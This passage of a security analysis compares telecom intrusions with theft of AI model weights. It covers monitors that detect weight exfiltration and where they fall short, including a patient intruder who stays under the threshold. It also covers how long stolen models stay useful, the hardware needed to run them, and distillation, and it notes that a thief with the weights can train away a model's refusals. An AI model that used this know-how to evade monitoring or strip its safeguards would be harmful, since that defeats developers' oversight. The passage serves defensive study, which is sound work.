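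In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited an intruder who wanted to avoid detection to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. That slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, the time needed to steal a 1 TB model rises from about one day to more than 200. (The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", but the example works only if this means gigabytes. At 1,000 gigabits a day, the theft would take eight days even without the check.) The tested models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, are much smaller than frontier models.

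A sufficiently patient intruder can still stay within the normal variation. To catch one, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence from many answers instead of judging each one separately. They first measure how often an honest server's answer fails to match the trusted rerun, then keep a running score that rises when there are more mismatches than expected.

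A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 5% of an honest server's answers fail to match, and 7% of a compromised server's. The score starts at 1. After each mismatch, the developer multiplies it by 7/5, and after each match by 93/95. On an honest server, the expected multiplier is

0.05 × 7/5 + 0.95 × 93/95 = 0.07 + 0.93 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem in probability then says that the chance of the score ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the monitoring goes on. On the compromised server the score does tend to grow, and it typically reaches 1,000 after about 1,800 answers.

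A single mismatch would not have exposed the intruder, since one unaltered answer in 20 also fails to match. But if each of the 1,800 answers contained 1,000 hidden bits, the intruder would have extracted about 225 kilobytes, or roughly one five-millionth of the weights. Even if the developer checked only one answer in 100, it would typically raise the alarm after 22.5 megabytes. Because the weights are so large, an intruder has to use the channel an enormous number of times to steal them, and each use adds to the evidence. A thief stealing a one-megabyte wiretap list could finish before an alarm that came at 22.5 megabytes.

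The guarantee about false alarms depends on the honest rate staying at the level the developer measured. If a software update raised it from 5% to 6%, the expected multiplier would be slightly above 1 and the guarantee would fail. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state this as an assumption. They tested the method on four models, and their tests included an intruder who knows the seed and changes a word only when two choices are almost tied. Checks of this kind cover only one route, so they would not detect an intruder who copied the weights from a backup or had also taken over the trusted machine.

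Model weights are larger than keys or wiretap lists, so their theft is more likely to be detected during the transfer. Once the transfer is over, their size no longer helps, and the developer has only what its logs recorded.

### What silence proves

No government or frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models are not known to have been state operations.

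A theft can stay out of the news either because the developer does not detect it or because the developer detects it and says nothing. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI had told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data was involved. The public learned of the break-in only because people inside the company talked to a reporter.

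How much the silence proves depends on how likely a theft would be to stay unreported. Call the probability that a state has stolen a particular developer's weights *p*, before considering the silence, and the chance that such a theft would stay unreported *u*. If there was no theft, assume that nobody reports one. Given the silence, the probability of a theft is

*pu* / (*pu* + 1 − *p*).

Take *p* to be 30% and *u* to be 80%. These are illustrations and not estimates. The result is

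0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70) ≈ 25.5%.

Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of a theft should still think there is a 25.5% chance after hearing nothing. Starting from the same 30%, other values of *u* give the following results.

| Chance that a theft stays unreported | Probability of a theft, given silence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 28.9% |
| 80% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 20% | 7.9% |

A lack of reported thefts would be reassuring only if most thefts became public. Experts told RAND that most well-resourced state attacks stay secret. If they are right, and thefts of weights are similar, the upper rows are more realistic than the lower ones. The chance that a theft has been reported also grows with time, so a lack of reports is stronger evidence that a model wasn't stolen if it was trained three years ago than if it was finished last month.

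The developer can judge better than the public whether a theft has occurred. Suppose it would detect 40% of thefts and disclose half of those, which is one way to arrive at the 80% figure. If it has looked and found nothing, *u* is 60% from its point of view, and the probability of a theft falls to 20.5%. If it could detect 90% of thefts, the probability after finding nothing would fall to about 4%. The public's estimate would still be 19%, because half of the detected thefts would remain secret.

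## How long the stolen material stays useful

An intruder stops receiving new calls once the carrier removes it from the intercept platform, but a thief that has copied a model's weights can use them just as fully after the developer discovers the theft. This is the first major difference between telephone systems and model weights as targets.

### Continuing access and finished copies

An intercept platform is valuable mainly for what it will carry next, such as tomorrow's calls and the targets investigators add next week, so an intruder has to stay in the network to collect it. Someone who has copied a file can use it without further access to the owner's systems.

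How much an owner gains by noticing a theft early depends on what is being stolen. Suppose an intruder would otherwise spend 12 months in an intercept platform and collect equally valuable material each month. A carrier that removes the intruder after three months prevents three-quarters of the loss. A developer prevents almost all of the loss if it interrupts the copying of its weights halfway, but once the copy is complete, it can only keep the thief away from its next model.

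Many intrusions give hackers both live access to a system and copies of its data. The Salt Typhoon hackers reportedly listened to live calls and copied call records. If the carriers are right that the hackers are out of their networks, the hackers can no longer listen to calls, but they still have the records.

| Stolen material | What ends its value | Who can end it | Cost of ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
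| Access to an intercept platform | Removal of the intruder | The carrier | An investigation, and new equipment where the old is suspect |
| Copy of an intercept target list | Investigators end the listed taps and start others | The agencies, in part | The surveillance they lose while starting again |
| Copy of call records | People change their numbers, jobs and habits | Nobody, for the records as a whole | No payment would do it |
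| Subscriber keys, for future traffic | New SIM cards | The carrier, if customers cooperate | About $7 per phone line in South Korea |
| Subscriber keys, for traffic already recorded | The conversations stop mattering | Nobody | No payment would do it |
| Copy of model weights | Better models make it less worth having, but it keeps its abilities | Nobody | No payment would do it, though others can spend money on staying ahead |

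### Target lists and call records

If every US wiretap order ran for its full 30 days without an extension, the taps on a list copied on a random day would have an average of 15 days left, and all of them would end within a month. A list stays current for longer if orders are extended or if it includes taps under foreign intelligence warrants, which usually last more than 30 days.

Some of what the thief learns does not expire. If an agent was on the list of tapped lines in March, the host country knew about that agent then and will still know in September. Once investigators discover the theft, they can stop trusting what they hear on those lines, which protects them from deception but doesn't bring back an agent who has already left the country.

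Call records stay true forever. If they show that two people spoke on 4 March 2022, no later event changes that. But they become less useful for finding people today. Suppose that each year 15% of customers change their number, or move house or job so that the old pattern no longer fits. After *t* years, the share of customers whose records are still current is

0.85ᵗ,

which is 72% after two years, 44% after five and 20% after ten. The 15% is an assumption, and diplomats probably move more often than dentists.

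Most of the records stolen from AT&T were at least 17 months old when the thieves copied them, and the company still paid a ransom. Some records become more useful with age. A junior official who makes careless calls in 2022 may be a minister in 2042, and an intelligence service with the records can look up whom the minister knew before there was any reason to hide it.

### Replacing stolen keys

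In April 2025 South Korea's largest carrier, SK Telecom, disclosed a breach of its subscriber database. Government investigators counted 26.96 million subscriber identities in the stolen data, covering effectively all of the company's customers, according to *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*. *Mind the SIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the thieves also got the keys. SK Telecom offered every customer a free new SIM card. Its finance chief put the one-off cost, including compensation for shops, at about 250 billion won (roughly $180 million), according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT*.

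Bizhankook counted about 24.6 million phone lines on the network, so the cost is around $7 a line. At that price, a carrier with 100 million customers would pay more than $700 million. The cards account for less than half of the cost per line, since Bizhankook put SK Telecom's cost at around 3,000 won (about $2) per card.

Replacing the cards also takes a long time. By late June SK Telecom had replaced 9.34 million, at a recent average of 30,000 a day, according to *SK Telecom resumes sign-ups after hacking fallout, braces for subsidy showdown*. At that pace, replacing the other 15 million or so would have taken about 500 days. Some customers never ask for a new card. Lee and colleagues interviewed 17 SK Telecom customers, and only nine had replaced theirs. The sample was tiny and not representative, but the interviews suggest why people did nothing. Many did not understand what a SIM card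 does, and felt that nothing they did would make much difference.

In the meantime, SK Telecom tied each customer's SIM card to that customer's phone and blocked suspicious attempts to connect. These measures hinder a criminal who wants to clone a card and take over someone's number, but they do nothing against an intelligence service that only records radio traffic, because it never connects to the network. U.S. Forces Korea, whose staff are obvious targets for such a service, published an advisory urging customers to replace their cards.

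Even a new card protects only future traffic, since the old key can still decrypt what the service recorded before the change.

### How quickly a stolen model falls behind

A developer cannot disable stolen weights by issuing a replacement. Even if it deletes its own copies, the thief's copy will still work. That copy loses value only as others build better models.

New AI models have been overtaking older ones quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks. However, Epoch AI counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, so a stolen model that falls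 to second place by half a point has lost very little of its value.

The time a thief would have needed to get an equally good model without stealing one matters more. A rough estimate is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed models on average. For each day from January to May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which that model would have been level with the overall leader. It counted the open model as level if it scored higher than the leader in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

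The average gap in scores was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the same data can support a lag of anywhere from four months to more than eight. The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot practise for, and that companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

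Estimates for hacking ability fall in the same range. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models in 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models had made in April. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. CAISI, an American government body that evaluates AI models, found that GLM-5.2, one of the open models AISI tested, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

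For a Chinese intelligence service, the more relevant comparison is with models from Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A service that stole the best American model would therefore gain about seven months on its own country's companies. It would gain more by stealing a finished model that the developer had not yet released.

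A state that wants to keep up with the leaders would have to steal a new model every few months. For this purpose, continuing access to a developer is worth much more than one finished copy, which makes the theft more like spying through a phone intercept system. It also carries the same risk, since each extra month in the network gives the intruder another chance to make a mistake that reveals the intrusion.

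### What an old model can still do

A stolen model that can help someone do serious harm on the day of the theft can give the same help ten years later. AISI says that releasing open models with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can withdraw the copies or monitor what people do with them. The same is true of stolen weights, except that fewer people have them at first.

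Anthropic has banned and reported accounts that used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Somebody using a stolen copy in the same way would not need an account, so Anthropic could not stop them with a ban.

The harm an old model can do also depends on how much the world has changed. In cybersecurity, defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws an older one would exploit. A model stolen in 2026 might find few ways into a well-maintained network in 2030, though many hospitals and factories run software that nobody has updated for years. The human body can't be repaired in the same way, and new vaccines take time to develop and distribute. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore stay dangerous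 for longer than one that could only write malicious software.

Rapid progress in open models would make a stolen model with dangerous abilities unimportant only if somebody published an equally dangerous one, which would give everyone those abilities. If developers refuse to publish such models, the stolen copy keeps its special value for much longer than the four to eight months that Epoch AI's figures suggest.

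More people may also get a copy, because someone else may steal it from the thief. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that apparently came from the NSA. Other hackers soon built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals. An intelligence service that steals weights could lose them the same way unless it protects them better than the NSA protected its tools.

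One use of stolen weights is to prepare attacks on organisations that run the same model. Developers can end this use by replacing the model, because the prepared attacks no longer have a
target once the organisations have switched. Developers replace their models often anyway, although a ministry that has installed one on its own site may take years to change it.

### Running a stolen model on one server

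An intelligence officer can read a stolen target list on a laptop. A stolen frontier model is useless without much more expensive hardware.

Companies run large models on accelerators, processors designed for this kind of calculation. An Nvidia H200 accelerator has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The 1.05 TB of weights in a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would fit on that server, with 78 GB to spare.

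The model needs the spare memory for its work. As it reads a text, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every fragment, so that the software does not have to calculate them again. Suppose the model has 64 layers, each list has 1,024 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes. One fragment then requires

2 × 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 262,144 bytes,

and 78 GB is enough for about 300,000 fragments. That is three conversations of 100,000 fragments each, or about 75,000 words. These are invented figures for a simple design, and some models use far less memory per fragment. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which would free another 525 GB but might make the model less accurate.

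One server would be fast enough for a small team. A model that uses all its weights must read all 1.05 TB from memory to produce each fragment of text. Its eight H200s can read about 38 TB a second, which limits output for one user to about 36 fragments, or 27 words, a second. That is faster than anyone reads. A model that uses only some of its specialist blocks at a time could go faster.

Running many copies takes far more hardware. A server could hold three copies of the model, each with 100,000 fragments of text in memory, so an intelligence service would need 334 servers, or nearly 2,700 accelerators, to run 1,000 copies at once. At an assumed price of $300,000 per server, that would cost about $100 million, ten times RAND's ceiling for a whole standard operation.

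Running even 1,000 copies would probably take less computing than training a new frontier model. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of processor-years. Running 1,000 copies on 334 servers, each with eight accelerators, would use nearly 2,700 processor-years in a year. But training runs have grown since GPT-4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, is about 24 times its estimate for GPT-4. A thief avoids paying to train the model but would still have to pay for the computing needed to use it heavily.

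### Code and know-how

To run the model, the thief also needs software that turns text into the right numbers, applies the layers in the right order, and divides the work between accelerators. A thief who can reach a server running the model may well find this code stored with the weights, and it is small enough to copy in seconds.

A thief who lacked the code that runs the model would have to reconstruct it. The sizes of the weight matrices reveal a lot about the architecture, and published software already supports many common designs. Small errors would be harder to find, since a wrong constant might produce fluent text that is slightly less accurate. The thief can check for such errors by putting the same questions to the stolen and public versions and comparing the answers, but only if the developer offers the model to the public.

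Skill also affects how much a thief gets out of a working model. Developers build software around their models that lets them run programs, keep notes and recover from mistakes during long tasks. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them. A country with a strong AI industry has engineers who do this work every day, but an intelligence service without such engineers might get mediocre results from a stolen frontier model.

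### Export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI accelerators to China and some other countries, though it has changed the rules several times. These controls affect large users far more than small ones. A state that needs one server can smuggle it in, or rent one in a third country through a front company. Acquiring 2,700 accelerators secretly is much harder. China also designs its own accelerators, but engineers would have to adapt the stolen model's software to them.

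Export controls therefore do little to stop a thief from running one copy. One copy may be enough for work in which a few experts ask difficult questions, such as weapons research. The controls are a greater obstacle to a state that wants to run thousands of copies for mass surveillance or a large hacking campaign.

Export controls on accelerators may also make theft more attractive. A state that cannot get enough accelerators to train a frontier model could steal one and use its limited supply to run it. The added incentive depends on how far behind the state's own models are and whether it needs to run a few copies or thousands.

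### Analysts for the call records

Storing and searching call records takes little hardware. At 27 GB a day, ten years of a large carrier's records would take up about 99 TB, which fits on a handful of hard drives. An ordinary server can search them for a phone number in seconds if they are indexed.

The main constraint is the number of people who can interpret the results. An analyst has to know the language, recognise that a number belongs to a minister's driver, and judge whether a weekly call to an unfamiliar number is to arrange a secret meeting or an ordinary appointment. One analyst spending a working day on each of 10,000 people would need about 45 years, at 220 working days a year. A service that has the records of 100 million people can study only a tiny fraction of them this way.

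AI models can do some of that reading. In the AT&T data, the average customer had about 500 records. If each record contains 50 fragments of text, the records of 10,000 people come to 250 million fragments. In 2024 RAND cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand fragments for running a model like GPT-4, so processing them all once would cost less than $1,250. Analysts would still have to check the results, because models, like people, can infer secret meetings that never happened.

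Stolen call records stay useful for longer now that AI models can analyze them with little human labor. An intelligence service that copied millions of records years ago, but never had enough analysts to study them, can now go back to the ones it ignored. It does not need to steal a frontier model to do this, since a freely available one would probably be good enough.

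## Other ways to obtain the same value

A state has less reason to break into a carrier or an AI company if it can get the same information or abilities more cheaply elsewhere. Suppose a target is worth *V* to a state, which already gets a share *s* of that value from a substitute. A theft adds only the rest. If it costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, it is worth attempting when

*q*(1 − *s*)*V* > *c*.

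If a target is worth $200 million, and an attempt to steal it has a 30% chance of success and costs $10 million (RAND's ceiling for a standard operation), the expected gain before costs is $60 million. The theft is then worthwhile unless a substitute supplies more than 83% of the target's value (1 − 10/60). The $200 million and the 30% are invented, but the example shows that a substitute has to be very good to deter a thief with a reasonable chance of success.

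### Signalling links between carriers

When a traveller from Chicago switches on a phone in Paris, the French carrier has to check the customer's account with the American carrier, which has to know where to send the customer's calls. Carriers exchange this information using two protocols, Signaling System No. 7 (SS7) and Diameter, which date from the 1970s and the 1990s, according to IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024). SS7's designers assumed that anyone with a connection was a trustworthy carrier, so someone who gains access to a connection today can abuse that trust. EPIC (2024) listed weaknesses known for more than a decade, including ones that let an attacker locate a phone, intercept its texts and eavesdrop on its calls.

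Accounts differ on how often this happens in the United States. Kevin Briggs, a CISA adviser writing in a personal capacity, told the FCC in 2024 that there had been "numerous incidents" of tracking and interception. CTIA, the carriers' lobbying group, replied that AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon had not detected any on their networks since 2018, IT Brew reported. Both statements may be true, because a carrier that mistakes a malicious request for a routine one will not detect an incident.

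CISA had already commissioned independent experts to study the problem. They finished in June 2022 and concluded that American networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and could be "readily compromised from anywhere in the world". They described the situation as "perilous and untenable", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They also warned that international connections could give attackers "trusted" access.

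The study was unclassified, but CISA kept it from the public for four years. Wyden (2025), in *Wyden Calls for Release of Unclassified Report on National Security Threats*, told the Senate that the agency had let his staff read it at its office in 2023 but refused to give Congress copies. EPIC requested it under freedom of information law in 2024, sued in 2025 and published it on 19 November 2026. A CISA spokeswoman had earlier played down the study as the work of the Biden administration, based on vulnerabilities dating back to the mid-1990s, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025). Old vulnerabilities remain a risk if carriers still use the protocol that contains them.

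Senator Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to set security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. That is doubtful, at least for signalling. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites a former US official who said the hackers used the SS7 signalling protocol for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said they did not use it to get into the carriers' networks.

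If the officials are right, the hackers had access to signalling links and still broke into at least nine companies. The limits of those links may explain why. They are suited to tracking or listening to particular phones in real time, whereas a carrier's stored records cover every customer and go back months or years. A spy who becomes interested in a minister today cannot use a signalling request to find out whom the minister called in 2022.

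Signalling access and stolen records can also be more useful together. Politico's report on the study, excerpted in EPIC's *US knew of ‘perilous’ telco vulnerabilities years before Salt Typhoon hacks*, quotes the experts' view that "unlawfully acquired data" combined with malicious network access was the largest threat to subscribers' communications. An intelligence service might find a person of interest in stolen call records, then use a signalling link to track that person's phone.

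### Spyware and purchased location data

Spyware is software that secretly copies what is on a phone. Unlike an intercept platform, it can defeat end-to-end encryption, because it can read a message after the phone has decrypted it. It can also turn on the microphone when nobody is making a call. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner wrote in November 2025 that foreign adversaries had exploited weaknesses in American phone networks to infect phones remotely, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Slam CISA for Hiding ‘Shocking’ Telecom Security Report*.

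For a single important target, spyware is often better than access to the carrier, but it does not scale well. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, charged a $500,000 installation fee, $650,000 for ten phones, and $800,000 for another hundred. At $8,000 per phone, infecting 10,000 phones would cost $80 million, and infecting all 100 million phones on a large network would cost $800 billion. Prices have surely changed, and a state can write its own spyware, but every infected phone gives security researchers another chance to find the spyware.

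Location data is much cheaper to collect in bulk. Many phone apps record their users' locations, which data brokers buy and resell. The New York Times' *Twelve Million Phones, One Dataset, Zero Privacy* (Thompson and Warzel, 2019) analysed a leaked file of more than 50 billion locations from the phones of over 12 million Americans. That is about 4,000 locations per phone, compared with about 500 records per customer in the AT&T theft. The file contained no names, but the journalists could identify people by where they slept and worked.

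An American law passed in 2024 bars brokers from selling location data that phone apps collect from Americans to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but a front company in another country could probably still buy some of it. This data can replace much of the location information in call records, and it is often more precise because a phone's satellite positioning is accurate to within metres. It does not show who called whom, and it leaves out people who do not use the apps.

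| Source | Contacts | Movements | Content | Intercept target list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling links | Partly, for chosen phones | Current location of chosen phones | Some calls and texts | No |
| Spyware | Yes, for infected phones | Yes, for infected phones | Yes, including encrypted messages | No |
| Purchased location data | Only by inference, from people being in the same place | Yes, for users of certain apps | No | No |
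| Stolen call records | Yes, for all customers | Often, by cell | No | No |

### Why the target list has no substitute

A foreign service cannot learn from any of these sources which of its agents the FBI is tapping. The list of wiretap targets records decisions by investigators and judges. Those decisions leave no trace on the agent's phone, which CALEA requires carriers to ensure. A spy who infected a tapped agent's phone would see the agent's messages but not the copy the carrier was sending to the FBI.

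To learn the decisions, an intelligence service has to reach someone who knows them or a written record of them. It could infect an investigator's phone or recruit an employee of the agency. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow until his arrest in 2001, searched the bureau's computer files for his own name to check whether he was under investigation. These methods are alternatives to breaking into a carrier, but they reach other copies of the same secret rather than a less closely guarded substitute for the list.

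The intercept target list therefore has a very low *s*, and call records have a higher one. A state with good spyware and plenty of purchased location data still gains the full value of the list.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

For AI models, the best-documented substitute is distillation, or training on another model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, extracting "billions of tokens" (fragments of text) in millions of exchanges (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

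| Company | Alleged period | American models used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Reasoning, writing, legal work and agent tasks for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and others | Software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation for Qwen |
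| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent tasks for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American developers do not offer their models in China, so Chinese AI companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid the origin of the requests. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the companies spread requests across pools of accounts to stay within usage limits.

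The agencies wrote that the distillation happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for it. If the claim is true, Beijing tolerated a commercial practice that broke American companies' terms of use. That would not make distillation a state operation, as Salt Typhoon appears to have been.

Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but the dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot AI also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

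The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. It also said distillation was common practice, including among American companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. A year earlier, DeepSeek had responded to a related charge by telling reviewers for the journal Nature that it had not trained R1 on reasoning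 examples copied from OpenAI's models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

The ministry has a point about American companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. The newspaper's complaint also has some merit, because the agencies listed models and dates but did not provide the account records or network data that would let outsiders check them. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations based on their own records, so the general claim does not depend on the agencies alone.

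The claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work is harder to assess. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. Ten billion distilled fragments would be less than a thousandth of that. Distillation could be the core only if text from a better model is worth far more than the same amount of ordinary text.

### What distillation transfers

The distiller sends many requests to a stronger model and collects the answers. It then trains its own model, called the student, to make those answers more probable. This resembles ordinary training, except that the text comes from the stronger model and can cover exactly the skills the student lacks.

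Training on a small number of a stronger model's answers can greatly improve a weaker model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Before training, the open model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. After training, and with a method that made it reason for longer, it solved 17, compared with 18 for the Gemini model. Thirty problems is a small test, and the open model had probably already learned most of the mathematics. The examples seem to have taught it to work through problems at length.

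Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested distillation on a larger scale by training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with their own model, R1. They also trained one of the same small models by trial and error, without R1's examples, which lets readers estimate how much the examples added.

| Test | Trial and error, 32 billion parameters | Distilled, 32 billion parameters | R1, 671 billion parameters | Share of the gap closed |
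|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The distilled model came closest to R1 in mathematics, where a good method matters most, and was further behind in science, where correct answers also depend on many facts. A distilled model cannot learn a fact from answers that never mention it, and a small one has less room to store facts. In the same experiments, a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the mathematics test.

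DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, but American developers often show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. The agencies list extracting the full reasoning among the Chinese companies' advanced tactics, which suggests that summaries alone were not enough.

Text also carries less information than the model that produced it. Suppose the original model gives one next word a probability of 90% and another 10%. A customer sees only the word it picks. To estimate the 90% with a standard error of one percentage point, the customer would have to collect about 900 picks, because

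√(0.9 × 0.1 / 900) = 0.01.

Someone with the weights can read both probabilities at once for any text. A thief could therefore distil a stolen large model into a small one that is cheaper to run, and get better results than a customer distilling the same model would.

Distillation also cannot easily transfer what the original model refuses to reveal. If a model declines to help with a biological weapon, a student model trained on its answers receives only refusals, whereas a thief with the weights can train the refusals away. Models the public cannot use are also hard to distil. Engadget explains that Anthropic released Fable to give the public some of the abilities of Mythos, a cybersecurity model restricted to participants in Project Glasswing. Moonshot AI allegedly distilled Fable, but there is no claim that it distilled Mythos.

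Distillation costs far less than a state operation. At an assumed price of $20 per million fragments, 10 billion fragments would cost $200,000, a fiftieth of RAND's ceiling for a standard operation. The text would total about 40 GB, which is easy to hide among ordinary customers' requests over several months. But the distiller depends on the developer to keep answering honestly. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that foreign companies relying on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. He was trying to discourage them, and open models' lag of only a few months suggests that their foundations have been fairly reliable so far, whatever part distillation played.

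### Algorithmic insights

A state could also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "algorithmic insights", meaning the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a better way to select training data, a method of improving a model after its main training, or a way to run it faster.

These improvements add up quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by half about every eight months. Over a year that is a factor of

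2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8,

so a developer with the latest methods could do with one processor what had taken nearly three a year before.

An insight is hard to keep secret because people have to know it to use it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which nearly all current language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They rated human spying and weaknesses in staff procedures as highly feasible routes for every category of attacker, including amateurs. These ratings are the informed opinions of only 20 participants.

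The known thefts from AI companies are better evidence that know-how is a target than that weights are. Linwei Ding took know-how from Google, and a hacker took it from OpenAI's messaging system. Neither is known to have taken weights.

Whether an insight is worth more than a model's weights depends on who steals it. Weights are useful immediately to anyone who can run them, but they remain one model. A company that learns a better training method can use it for every model it builds until a better method replaces it. Suppose a stolen set of methods halves the computing a rival needs, and the rival would otherwise have taken eight months to discover them itself. If it spends $1 billion a year on training, the theft saves it

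$1 billion × 8/12 × 1/2 ≈ $333 million.

A state that spends $10 million a year would save only $3.3 million. It might prefer a finished model it could never have afforded to train, or it could sell the methods to someone with more processors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the value of particular thefts, but they agree about who benefits.

A thief who steals a model's weights may also gain insights, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind the model. Some insights also become obvious once a product is on sale. When OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, its competitors learned that the approach worked, even though they could not see how OpenAI had trained it.

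### Do substitutes make theft more or less likely?

A state whose companies can distill most of a model's abilities for $200,000 may have little reason to spend $10 million on stealing its weights. But the effort that companies put into distillation may instead show how badly they want these abilities, and theft might satisfy that demand better.

Distillation is limited evidence of strong demand for model weights. A company that pays $200,000 for distilled text shows that it values the text at $200,000 or more, but not that it or its government would pay 50 times as much and risk a diplomatic crisis for the weights. The distillers are also businesses, which can buy subscriptions through a reseller much more easily than they can break into a guarded data center.

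However, the substitute has to be very good before theft stops being worthwhile. With the invented figures used earlier, a state that already gets 90% of a released model's value through distillation can expect to gain only $6 million from a $10 million operation, so the theft is not worth attempting. If distillation supplies only half of the value, the expected gain is $30 million. Nobody has measured the real share, and the results in *DeepSeek-R1* suggest that it varies by skill.

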